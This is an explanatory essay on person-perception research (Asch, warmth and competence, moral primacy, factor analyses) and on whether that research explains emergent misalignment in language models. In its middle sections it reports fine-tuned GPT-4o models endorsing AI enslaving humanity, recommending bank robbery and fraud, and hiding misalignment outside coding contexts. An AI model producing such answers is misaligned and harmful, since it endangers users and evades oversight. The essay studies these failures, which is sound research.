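# The Primacy of Moral Character in Person Perception, and Whether It Explains Emergent Misalignment

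## Two findings and the proposed link between them

Person perception is how people judge what others are like. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s. Since the late 1990s, a number of them have come to believe that moral character (traits such as honesty, fairness and trustworthiness) matters more in these judgments than friendliness or ability. This claim is called moral primacy.

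Emergent misalignment is a failure of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers first described it in 2025, after they trained a finished model a little further on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour and found that it then behaved badly on subjects the examples did not cover.

One proposed explanation links the two findings through the human-written text that language models learn from. If people sort one another by moral character, their writing should reflect this, and a model trained on it may learn to sort people the same way. Training the model on a single kind of wrongdoing could then make its whole character worse. This explanation sounds plausible, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

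### Traits, impressions and the two-dimensional model

A trait is a stable characteristic, such as bravery or stubbornness, that people infer from how someone speaks and acts. A global impression is the overall judgment of that person, on a scale from negative to positive. Much research on person perception is about how people get from traits to a global impression.

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of traits aloud to college students. One group of 90 heard about a person who was intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another 76 students heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Each student wrote a sketch of the person and then chose the better-fitting word from each of several pairs of opposites. Changing that one word reversed many of these choices. Of the students who had heard "warm", 91% picked "generous"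 over "ungenerous", while a large majority of the "cold" group picked "ungenerous". Choices about happiness, humour and popularity shifted in the same way. When Asch left both words out, 23 of 56 students inferred that the person was warm, and their other choices were almost identical to those of the group that had heard the word.

However, students judged the warm person and the cold person to be about equally honest, reliable and serious. Asch took this as evidence against a simple halo effect, in which a general good or bad feeling about someone affects judgments of every trait in the same way.

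Asch's figures do not support the claim, often made in textbooks, that his study proves warmth matters most. Nauts and colleagues replicated the study with 1,023 participants, in a paper that reuses Asch's title, *Forming Impressions of Personality*, and asked people to rank the traits by importance. Among those who saw the "warm" list, 55.3% put "intelligent" first and only 19.5% put "warm" first. They point out that in Asch's own data, 6 of 42 students ranked warmth highest, which is what chance would give with seven traits. Asch showed that one trait can reshape an impression, but his study left open which kind of trait matters most.

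The two-dimensional model grew out of a sorting task. In 1968 Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan gave students 64 trait words and asked them to group the ones likely to occur in the same person. Words that students often grouped together counted as close, and words they kept apart counted as distant. Multidimensional scaling then placed the words on a two-dimensional map that reproduced these distances as closely as possible. Two axes described the map well. One ran from socially bad traits to socially good ones, such as warm, sociable and sincere. The other ran from intellectually bad traits to intellectually good ones, such as intelligent, persistent and skillful. Rosenberg was less committed to two dimensions than later psychologists were. According to *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, he and Olshan repeated the task in 1970 with a different set of 60 traits and found that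 three dimensions fitted better.

In *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick built a general theory from the two axes. They argue that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Warmth covers the perceived intentions, and competence covers the perceived ability. They cite a study of 200 trait terms in which warmth (weighted 0.58) and competence (0.42) together accounted for 97% of the variance in global evaluations. The two dimensions also describe stereotypes. In all 19 nations studied by then, people saw the rich as competent but cold and the old as warm but not very competent.

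The difficulty is deciding what counts as warmth. Fiske and colleagues include friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Some of their main evidence comes from the laboratory of Bogdan Wojciszke, who called the relevant scale "morality" and used words such as fair, honest and righteous. A charming swindler would score high on friendliness but low on sincerity and morality, and psychologists still disagree about whether such traits belong to one dimension. In *Navigating the Social World* (2021), Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, the proponents of five competing models, agreed on two dimensions, one of which includes both friendliness and morality as facets. *Moral Character* instead treats morality as separate from warmth and more important.

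### The insecure-code experiment

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that answers like those in the examples become more likely. Developers routinely fine-tune models, for instance to make them better at customer service or programming.

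Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o for their paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in January 2026. They trained it on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that none of the answers warned the user about the vulnerability. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the place of AI in the world.

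Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. More surprisingly, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. Other answers contained violent or otherwise harmful advice.

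Betley and colleagues also pre-registered 48 questions, fixing the list before they tested the models on it. The rate of misaligned answers to these questions was 6%. This is the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads, because nobody could have picked the questions for the striking answers they drew. The great majority of answers stayed ordinary, so any account on which the model's character has changed must allow for a change that shows only occasionally.

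Whether the misalignment appears can also depend on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. They sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions. The model looked almost entirely aligned under standard conditions, but when its instructions set up a coding context, it still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the questions.

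The effect does not depend on code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 user queries in each of several subject areas and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and more of it than the insecure code did. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained to give bad advice on car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked it for ten ideas, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

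### Directions inside a model

Researchers can look for the cause of such a change inside the model as well as in its answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. In one layer of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving a point along one of them makes the model's text more formal, for example, or more hostile.

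Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, show how to find the direction for a trait. They had Qwen respond to ten everyday scenarios while playing characters from one end of a trait scale, such as joyful, and then while playing characters from the other end, such as miserable. With five characters and three attempts at each scenario, this gave 150 candidate responses for each end of the scale. They kept those that expressed the trait clearly, averaged the activations for each end, and subtracted one average from the other:

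direction = average activation (joyful) − average activation (miserable)

Averaging washes out most of what is peculiar to a given scenario, and what remains should be the difference that the trait makes.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. For vectors *u* and *v*, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|). The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, vectors pointing east and north-east have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so researchers take even moderate values seriously.

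Directions can agree even if the model doesn't use them, so researchers test whether it does by changing its activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing, and ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal effect on it.

### The explanation in three steps

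With these terms the proposed explanation of emergent misalignment comes down to three claims:

1. People organise their impressions of others largely by moral character.
2. Language models learn this organisation from human text and represent it in their activations.
3. Fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour moves the model along the moral scale, and other kinds of bad conduct come with the move.

Betley and colleagues' experiment established the effect that needs explaining, but on its own it supports none of the three steps. The studies by Asch and by Fiske and colleagues bear on step 1, although their results concern warmth in the broad sense and the explanation needs morality in particular. Geng and colleagues supply evidence for step 2. In the one model they examined, the relations among trait directions resembled those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, but they did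 not test whether this structure affects the model's behaviour. For step 3, OpenAI researchers found a direction in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. None of these studies tests the whole explanation.

There is also a gap between steps 1 and 2. Moral primacy is a claim about weight, that honesty counts for more than wit when people form an overall impression of someone. Step 3 depends on a claim about structure, that vices go together, so a character who cheats customers will probably also lie to friends. A model could learn that vices go together from novels and news reports even if their readers cared more about wit than about honesty. The 0.58 that Fiske and colleagues cite is a weight. Rosenberg's sorting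 task is closer to what the explanation needs, because participants judged which traits occur in the same person.

### Three scales that could do the work

If fine-tuning does move a model along some scale from good to bad, that scale could be moral character, social warmth in the narrow sense of friendliness and sociability, or a general evaluation that applies to anything, including tools, meals and arguments. Each would lead us to expect different changes in the rest of the model's behaviour after fine-tuning on insecure code.

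| Scale | What should spread | What should stay much as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Moral axis (evil to good) | Deceit, cruelty, advice that exploits or harms the user | Friendly manner, skill, taste |
| Social warmth (cold to friendly) | Curt, distant or hostile manner | Honesty, skill, taste |
| General evaluative axis (bad to good) | Wrongdoing, along with shoddy work, false statements and poor taste | Only qualities that people regard as neither good nor bad |

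The evaluative axis is the hardest to rule out, because it overlaps with the others. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) had people rate many kinds of concepts on pairs of opposites such as hard and soft or fast and slow, and the leading factor in the ratings was consistently evaluation, or good versus bad. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model*, compared this factor with warmth and competence by asking 73 American adults how most Americans view 23 social groups. Evaluation correlated 0.80 with warmth and 0.48 with competence, while warmth and competence hardly correlated with each other (0.11). The warmth score used only two items, warm and friendly, neither of which describes morality.

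A correlation is the cosine similarity between two sets of scores after subtracting each set's average. If relations inside a language model are anything like those in these ratings, the directions for two scales with different meanings could easily have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A close match between the misalignment direction and a morality direction would then be weak evidence that the misalignment direction represents morality rather than a correlated scale.

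The reported answers count against social warmth as the full explanation, since running a Ponzi scheme takes charm. They do less to separate the moral axis from the evaluative one, since bank robbery is bad on both. The training data are also ambiguous: insecure code is poor workmanship, and handing it over without a warning also betrays the user, though Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the user had asked for such code for a class. A more direct test would be to ask the fine-tuned model for things with little moral content, such as a recipe or a choice between two paintings, and check whether these get worse too. OpenAI's misalignment score could not detect this, because it is the percentage of answers that a second language model judges misaligned, and a dull recipe would not count.

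## Whether morality is a separate dimension, and a single one

Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people judge morality separately from friendliness and ability. If people did not, a language model would have no distinct moral axis to learn from human text. The evidence that honesty, kindness and courage belong on one scale is more mixed. If they do not, a failure in one gives no reason to expect failures in the others.

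### Which traits people use to judge morality

For a long time, researchers chose for themselves which traits counted as warm, and their choices varied. Goodwin (2015) lists five sets of words that papers used to measure warmth. One included morality and trustworthiness, while another consisted of sociability alone.

Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, let ordinary people decide instead. Groups of participants went through 170 traits and rated how useful each would be for judging someone's moral character, warmth or abilities. The scale ran from 1 (not at all useful) to 9 (extremely useful). From the results the researchers picked 32 traits in four groups of eight, with these average ratings:

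| Group | Traits | Usefulness for judging morality | Usefulness for judging warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, less warm | courageous, fair, principled, responsible, just, honest, trustworthy, loyal | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Warm, less moral | warm, sociable, happy, agreeable, enthusiastic, easygoing, funny, playful | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Moral and warm | humble, kind, forgiving, giving, helpful, grateful, empathetic, cooperative | 7.30 | 7.47 |
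| Ability | athletic, musical, creative, innovative, intelligent, organized, logical, clever | 3.94 | 3.84 |

The second group of traits is close to what other psychologists call sociability. It differs clearly from the first, and people can easily think of someone who has the traits in one group but not the other. Goodwin's example is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled and brave in wartime but notoriously severe with his students.

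The separation is only partial, however. Even the traits in the first group scored above the midpoint of the scale for judging warmth, and the third group scored high for judging both warmth and morality. Morality will therefore look more distinct from warmth when researchers measure it with "honest" and "fair" than with "kind" and "helpful". These scores don't measure how much each group affects overall impressions.

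Researchers also need ratings of real people, because these ratings don't establish how people describe their acquaintances. Someone may think that honesty is poor evidence of warmth and still call the same acquaintances honest and warm.

### Two factors or three

In Study 1a of *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016), 507 online participants each rated six people they knew on 18 traits, using a scale from 1 to 9. The six people were someone they liked, someone they disliked, someone they respected, someone they did not respect, a parent, and a teacher or mentor. Six traits concerned morality (such as honest and fair), six concerned sociability (such as friendly and extroverted) and six concerned competence (such as capable and talented).

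The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying judgments could have produced a set of ratings. If participants who call a teacher honest nearly always also call the teacher fair, a single factor can account for both answers. The analysis takes the correlations among all 18 traits and finds the two, three or four factors that best reproduce them. An extra factor always improves the match at least slightly, so the measure of fit has to take the number of factors into account.

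Landy and colleagues used the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² measures how far the observed correlations differ from the ones the factors imply, and N is the number of participants. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed correlations minus the number of independent quantities the analysis estimates. If the model were exactly right, χ² would equal df on average, and the RMSEA would be close to zero. By convention, an RMSEA above .10 means poor fit, .08 to .10 marginal fit, .05 to .08 acceptable fit, and below .05 good fit.

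Two factors gave a mean RMSEA of .13, which is poor. Three factors gave .08, and four gave .07. For example, with 18 traits and 507 participants, a two-factor model has 118 degrees of freedom, and an RMSEA of .13 corresponds to a χ² of about 1,130. A three-factor model has 102 degrees of freedom, and an RMSEA of .08 corresponds to a χ² of about 430. The third factor removes most of the misfit, but the model's fit is still on the border between marginal and acceptable.

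Other methods of counting factors also gave more than two. For example, Landy and colleagues compared their data with random data and found three to six factors that chance could not explain, depending on whom participants were rating. For the liked person and the parent, one of the other methods could be interpreted as showing four or even five factors.

The three factors may have appeared only because the researchers chose traits from three groups. Study 1b, with another 414 participants, partly addressed this objection by using 18 traits, half of which belonged to two groups at once. For example, "compassionate" is both moral and sociable, "disciplined" is both moral and competent, and "enthusiastic" is both sociable and competent. Three recognisable factors appeared again for all four people each participant rated.

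More surprisingly, morality correlated more strongly with competence than with sociability (.53 versus .30 in Study 1a, and .56 versus .26 in Study 1b). When Landy and colleagues allowed only two factors, the moral traits tended to group with the competence traits, which left sociability by itself. Under the two-dimensional model of Fiske and colleagues, we would expect morality to group with sociability instead.

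Part of the link between morality and competence seems to come from the people doing the judging. In six studies with 1,567 participants, Stellar and Willer (*Unethical and Inept?*, 2019) found that people used moral information to judge competence and rated immoral people as less competent. They did so even though they believed that morality and competence were unrelated. In one study, the people they judged had cheated on laboratory tasks.

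This affects how to test the explanation of emergent misalignment, because people's judgments of morality are not fully separate from their judgments of competence. Their correlation of .53 means that they share about 28% of their variance, compared with 9% for morality and sociability. A model that had learned this structure from people could do somewhat worse work as its character got worse. A loss of skill after fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence for a general evaluative axis over a moral one.

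### One dimension with two facets

Many psychologists distinguish morality from sociability but treat both as parts of one dimension. Fiske and colleagues call warmth "the moral-social dimension" because they see sincerity and good nature as both prosocial. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007) measured morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) separately from sociability (likeable, warm, friendly). They found that the moral traits best predicted how people evaluated their own groups, but still treated the two as components of a larger dimension. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues also hold this view, as does the social psychologist Vincent Yzerbyt.

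Some of these researchers have found three factors in their own data. Brambilla and colleagues (2011) asked people how relevant various traits were for forming an impression, and three factors described the answers better than two. Brambilla and colleagues still wrote that they did not mean to question the two-dimensional view, but Landy and colleagues think they should have questioned it.

Standard questionnaires treat morality as a facet of warmth in the broad sense, which is also called communion. For example, *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* describes a measure of moral character with items from the "communion morality" facet of an existing inventory.

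Both sides can accept three factors, so the dispute is about whether morality and sociability belong to a single higher-order dimension. If they do, they should correlate more closely with each other than morality does with competence. In all ten of Landy and colleagues' analyses, morality correlated more closely with competence than with sociability. Goodwin describes a similar result for stereotypes of 90 social groups, where morality was no more closely related to sociability than either was to competence. Americans saw judges, firefighters and librarians as more moral than sociable, and salespeople and politicians as more sociable than moral.

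Defenders of the facet view could reply that the results of such comparisons depend on the choice of traits. The competence traits in Study 1a all concern ability. They leave out assertiveness, which many two-dimensional theories also place under competence and which seems less likely to correlate with honesty. The sociability traits include "playful" and "extroverted", which have little to do with good intentions. Including more traits related to ambition and kindness could bring morality and sociability closer together. Study 1b answers the part about kindness, since it added "compassionate", "humble" and "respectful" and found the correlation with sociability no higher, but it didn't include ratings of assertiveness.

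There is also evidence that people handle information about morality and sociability differently. Landy and colleagues cite older experiments in which participants who received mixed good and bad information about someone judged the person's morality negatively and their sociability positively. The moral judgments were hard to change, while the sociability judgments changed quickly with new information. People also seem to regard extroversion, but not honesty, as a kind of skill. Together with the correlations, these differences make the case for separate dimensions stronger than the case against them, at least for judgments of individuals.

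The explanation of emergent misalignment depends on how strongly judgments of morality and friendliness correlate, and doesn't require settling the question of the higher dimension. The correlation is about .3, so people who think badly of someone's morals are only a little more likely to find the person unfriendly. A model with the same structure could become deceitful and keep most of its friendly manner.

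### Virtues that make a bad person worse

Even if morality is separate from sociability, it could still be a collection of different traits. Psychologists' lists of the virtues overlap only partly. Goodwin compares one list of justice, bravery and kindness with another of compassion, fairness, respect for authority, loyalty and temperance. Questionnaires can miss such differences when their items are too similar. The five items in *Testing Education and Accountability* (just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy) had an internal consistency of .96 out of 1, but they are nearly synonyms.

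*When a virtue is not a virtue* (Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues, 2014) divides moral traits into two kinds. Core goodness traits, such as kindness and honesty, improve people's view of anyone's moral character, including a terrorist's or a Nazi's. Value commitment traits, such as dedication and discipline, improve people's view of a good person but worsen their view of a bad one, so they judge a Nazi more harshly if he is dedicated.

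Dedication seems to worsen judgments of a bad person because it suggests a stronger belief in the cause, not because it makes the person more effective. *Moral Character* found that intelligence, which should also make a bad person more effective, worsened judgments less than dedication and commitment did. Two further studies measured how effective the person seemed and how strongly the person seemed to believe in the cause. Only perceived belief accounted for the effect.

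Royzman and Hagan (2017) think the distinction between the two kinds of trait is an artefact of how people read the words. In their view, people take "a dedicated Nazi" to mean someone dedicated to Nazism, but "a kind Nazi" to mean someone kind to everybody, including the regime's victims. When Royzman and Hagan specified that the person was kind to other Nazis, kindness, like dedication, made the person look worse.

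*Moral Character* accepts this result but disputes the conclusion. It argues that nobody can be dedicated to every cause, because causes conflict, so dedication always has a limited object, whereas a person can be kind to both Nazis and their opponents. The difference in scope therefore comes from the words' meanings, not from the experiment. This seems right, but it makes the difference between dedication and kindness one of degree rather than kind. Kindness limited to one's comrades counts against a Nazi just as dedication does. Loyalty, which Goodwin and colleagues put among the clearly moral traits, seems to have the same problem, since a person is usually loyal to someone in particular.

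Kindness can be thought of as adding to a person's moral score, whatever the score was before, while dedication multiplies it, pushing a positive score up and a negative one further down. A single scale from evil to good can accommodate both, but the virtues need not all rise and fall together along it. People see the worst villains as cruel, dishonest and highly committed. If a model's character moved towards the evil end of such a scale, we would expect it to lose honesty and kindness, but would have no reason to expect it to lose persistence or discipline.

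### How people add up what they know

People can judge whether someone is good or bad overall, whatever the virtues have in common. In *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, Landy and Perry (2024) ran four preregistered studies and a supplementary one, with 720 participants in total, to learn how people form these judgments. They measured the importance of traits in five ways, and across these measures, participants gave the most importance to honest, helpful, compassionate, loyal and responsible.

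Landy and Perry also tested the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that a person can have too much of a virtue. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, they report that the more often a person showed a moral trait, the more moral participants thought the person was, and that this relationship was linear right up to extreme levels. They give the example of Sam, a colleague who always tells the truth, even when it is cruel. Sam seems less moral because of a lack of compassion, not because of extreme honesty.

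The overall judgment looked like a simple average of all the relevant information. Suppose honesty is worth 4 points and good table manners are worth 1. Learning that an honest person also has good table manners would then lower the judgment from 4 to 2.5, whereas adding the points would raise it to 5.

Two other works complicate this. In their review, *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, Landy and Adriazola (2026) propose that the average gives extra weight to negative information, though they say the research behind this is limited. *Different algorithmic models underlie virtue and vice attribution* compares averaging with Bayesian models, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as new evidence arrives. In its two experiments, people's judgments of virtue and vice seemed to follow different rules, and the best-fitting rule depended on how the information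 was structured.

Averaging requires a common scale, because honesty and compassion must be in the same units to have a mean. To that extent, these results support a single moral axis. But they concern how people combine traits they already know about, whereas the explanation of emergent misalignment depends on inferring unknown traits from known ones. Someone could average the known traits into one score without making any such inference.

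### Different types of bad person

Dimakis (2024), in *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon, tested this inference. Dimakis first compiled 50 characteristics of a bad person from earlier research and students' suggestions. A second group of students (121 after exclusions) then sorted the characteristics into piles, each representing one type of person. They usually made five to seven piles, and the most common names for them were "narcissist", "psychopath" and "abuser".

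By the usual statistical criteria, three clusters described the students' sorting best, roughly a violent person, a bigoted person and a selfish person. Dimakis preferred seven (psychopath, criminal, abuser, bigot, bully, narcissist and manipulator) because they matched the students' own labels better. The share of students who put all the relevant cards, or all but one, in the same pile ranged from 78% for the bigot to 37% for the abuser.

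The main experiment had 250 participants. Each read about several people, one at a time, with three characteristics for each. One person might think the world revolves around them, always put themselves first and be very critical of others. Participants then rated, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 11 (extremely likely), whether this person would also have other characteristics, for example whether they would hurt animals for pleasure. The mean ratings for the four main types were:

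| Unseen characteristic | Psychopath | Abuser | Bigot | Narcissist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic (murder, cruelty to animals) | 9.77 | 7.22 | 4.01 | 3.26 |
| Abusive (assault, child abuse) | 10.02 | 9.99 | 6.23 | 5.31 |
| Bigoted (racism, homophobia) | 7.52 | 7.74 | 10.40 | 7.12 |
| Narcissistic (selfishness, arrogance) | 8.88 | 9.44 | 9.69 | 10.40 |

The type of badness clearly matters, since a bigot seems far more likely to hold another bigoted view than to hurt animals. General badness matters too. Participants thought a narcissist was quite likely to be a racist, although nothing in the description concerned race, while people described as moral, such as someone who is kind and keeps promises, averaged only 2.09 across the same unseen characteristics.

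Dimakis compared statistical models that predicted these inferences from the type of person, from moral distance, or from both. Moral distance is the gap between how immoral the person seemed and how immoral the unseen characteristic seemed. For psychopathic characteristics, type explained 52% of the variance in the ratings, distance explained 33%, and the two together explained 54%. For bigoted characteristics, the figures were 29%, 5% and 31%. Adding distance to type improved the fit significantly for three of the four kinds of characteristic, but not for narcissistic ones. Adding distance in competence and sociability did not improve the fit further.

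The dissertation presents this as strong evidence against a one-dimensional model of moral character. That is fair if one dimension has to explain everything, but the results still supported a moral scale in addition to the types. The experiment probably favoured the types, because the characteristics within each were so similar. Anyone would expect a person who thinks gay people should have fewer rights to think the same of transgender people, even without a mental picture of "the bigot". The participants were also students at one university, most of them white and liberal, and people elsewhere may picture different types of immoral people.

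The table also shows an asymmetry that matters for emergent misalignment. Participants were confident that a psychopath would be selfish and arrogant (8.88) but doubted that a selfish and arrogant person would be a psychopath (3.26). Moral distance cannot explain this, since the distance between two points is the same in both directions. People seem to reason more as if each kind of wrongdoing had a threshold, so that anyone bad enough to murder is bad enough to be selfish. Rarity may also contribute, since murder is much less common than arrogance and people need stronger evidence to suspect someone of it.

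Emergent misalignment often goes the other way, from minor wrongdoing, such as insecure code or bad advice about cars, to serious wrongdoing, such as bank robbery and the enslavement of humanity. If the model had simply learned to make inferences like the Oregon students', training on minor wrongdoing should mostly have produced other minor wrongdoing. Either the training examples suggest a much worse character than they appear to, or the model generalises in a way that people do not. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to show how far they organise traits as people do.

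### A general factor in real character

All of this concerns how people see one another. But vices could also occur together in real people, and a language model could learn this from accurate descriptions of them. In personality psychology, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) propose a common core of this kind, the dark factor, which they define as a general tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. They argue that the "dark triad" (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) and other traits such as spitefulness and sadism are all expressions of this one disposition.

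The dark factor is the closest thing in psychology to a single axis of bad character. But it comes mainly from self-report questionnaires, so it describes how people differ from one another and is not direct evidence of how they judge others. *Moral Character* mentions it cautiously, as "purportedly" going beyond the dark triad.

*Agreement on the perception of moral character* (Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 2014) compared people's ratings of their own character with their acquaintances' ratings of them. The raters agreed about a general factor of good or bad character, and they still agreed about separate traits after the researchers removed that factor. A person can thus be better than average overall and still be known to friends as unfair. This resembles Dimakis's result, in which the general scale and the particular types both mattered.

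Actual conduct looks much less unified when one examines a single act at a time. In a famous study from 1928, Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation correlated only about .20 with their honesty in another. Sceptics have cited this figure ever since as proof that character does not exist. But weak correlations between single acts are compatible with a strong disposition, because so many other things influence each act. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of *k* acts each, when single acts correlate *r*:

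*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .20 and *k* = 20, the result is .83. *Moral Character* describes a more recent study that fits this pattern, in which Meindl and colleagues (2015) had college students report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Students' averages for each trait in one half of the study correlated with their averages in the other half at between .66 and .97.

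The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuned models. A model's character may have changed generally even if few of its answers are misaligned, but a handful of answers would be a poor way to detect the change.

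## How much moral traits weigh in overall impressions

People could judge morality separately from other traits and still give it little weight. For example, someone choosing a travelling companion might notice that one candidate is honest and another is funny, and care mainly about humour. If moral primacy holds, people seldom choose this way.

### Ratings of real people

*On the Dominance of Moral Categories in Impression Formation* (Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski, 1998) reports an early test that compared morality with competence only, in four studies with 342 university students. When the students judged real people, their ratings of morality predicted their overall impression better than their ratings of competence did. When they read about invented people, the morality of the behaviour mostly determined whether the impression was positive or negative, and competence only made it a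 little stronger or weaker. Morality outweighed competence more among women than among men.

This study cannot separate honesty from friendliness, because it and similar studies measured "morality" partly with sociable traits such as "cheerful" (Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues, 2012, *You want to give a good impression?*). The results therefore show that warmth in the broad sense outweighs competence, but not which part of warmth is responsible.

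Goodwin and colleagues separated moral character from warmth. Their participants rated people from their own lives and US presidents on a range of traits, and gave an overall impression of each person. Purely moral traits such as honesty predicted these impressions best, even better than traits such as kindness, which are both moral and warm. After the researchers removed shared variance, the purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variance in impressions as the purely warm ones.

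That figure is easy to misread, and a small example with invented numbers helps. Suppose that ratings of morality correlate .7 with overall impressions, ratings of warmth correlate .5 with them, and the two sets of ratings correlate .5 with each other. Squaring the first two correlations gives the variance that each explains alone, 49% for morality and 25% for warmth. We can't simply add these, because people who seem honest also tend to seem warm, and some of the variance counts towards both figures. The variance that the two explain together is

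*R*² = (.7² + .5² − 2 × .7 × .5 × .5) / (1 − .5²) = .39 / .75 = .52

Adding morality to warmth raises the variance explained from 25% to 52%, while adding warmth to morality raises it only from 49% to 52%. Morality therefore uniquely explains 27 percentage points, nine times the 3 points that warmth uniquely explains. The two predictors share the remaining 22 points, which can't be attributed to either one alone.

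In this example, morality alone explained about twice as much as warmth alone. The ratio of nine comes mostly from the overlap between them. If the two traits correlated at .3, roughly what Landy and colleagues found for morality and sociability, the gains would be 33 and 9 points, and the ratio would be less than four. So "almost eight times" means that once we know how honest someone seems to the person judging, knowing how sociable they seem improves our prediction very little, not that people care eight times as much about honesty as about friendliness.

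Competence also added little to predictions of people's impressions of most targets in these studies, but it did help predict their impressions of presidents. This makes sense if people judge presidents partly by how well they do their job.

Ratings of acquaintances have a further weakness: someone may call a colleague dishonest because they already dislike him. Goodwin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Raters who did not know the hypothesis recorded how much each obituary conveyed about the dead person's morality, warmth and competence, and how favourable it was. Other adults, who were reading about these people for the first time, then gave their overall impressions of them. Moral information explained over two and a half times as much variance in these impressions as warmth information did, once shared variance was removed. This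 held even when the researchers allowed for obituaries containing more moral information. Warmth and competence also contributed independently.

A ratio of two and a half is probably a better guide than eight, since the readers had no earlier feelings about the people they judged. The obituaries are also the closest of these materials to language models' training text, because journalists wrote them for ordinary readers. But they flatter their subjects and contain few villains.

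### Experiments with invented people and groups

Experimenters can establish the direction of influence by assigning traits to a person. Goodwin and colleagues did this for 12 social roles, including surgeon, judge, close friend, daughter's fiancé and store cashier. Moral traits affected overall impressions more than warm traits for 75% of the roles and equally for the rest. The difference was larger for roles that people considered more important. Each participant saw only one set of traits and applied it to all 12 roles, so nobody had to choose openly between moral and warm traits. This makes it unlikely that participants favoured moral traits just because doing so seemed respectable.

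Brambilla and colleagues asked whether the same holds for groups. They told Italian students to imagine that an unfamiliar people, the Ortandesi, would soon be immigrating to Italy. The description rated the Ortandesi high or low on morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy), sociability (friendly, warm, likeable) or competence (intelligent, competent, skilful). In Study 1, each of the 105 students learned about one of these dimensions. In Study 2, each of 112 students learned about all three. They gave their overall impression on a scale from 1 to 7:

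| Dimension | Study 1, high | Study 1, low | Gap | Study 2, high | Study 2, low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.58 | 1.94 | 3.64 | 4.53 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Sociability | 4.88 | 3.56 | 1.32 | 3.86 | 3.07 | 0.79 |
| Competence | 4.73 | 3.30 | 1.43 | 3.94 | 2.99 | 0.95 |

In both studies, morality affected the overall impression more than twice as much as either of the other dimensions. In Study 1, most of that difference came from negative traits. A dishonest group scored 1.62 points below an unfriendly one, while an honest group scored 0.70 points above a friendly one.

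To check whether "honest" is simply a more flattering word than "friendly", the researchers had 41 other students rate how favourable the words were, from −5 to 5. The averages were similar (4.02 for morality, 3.88 for sociability and 3.50 for competence). This is a fairly weak check, because each student rated only one of the three sets and none rated the absence of these traits. Being low in honesty may well sound worse than being low in friendliness, even if the positive words are equally favourable.

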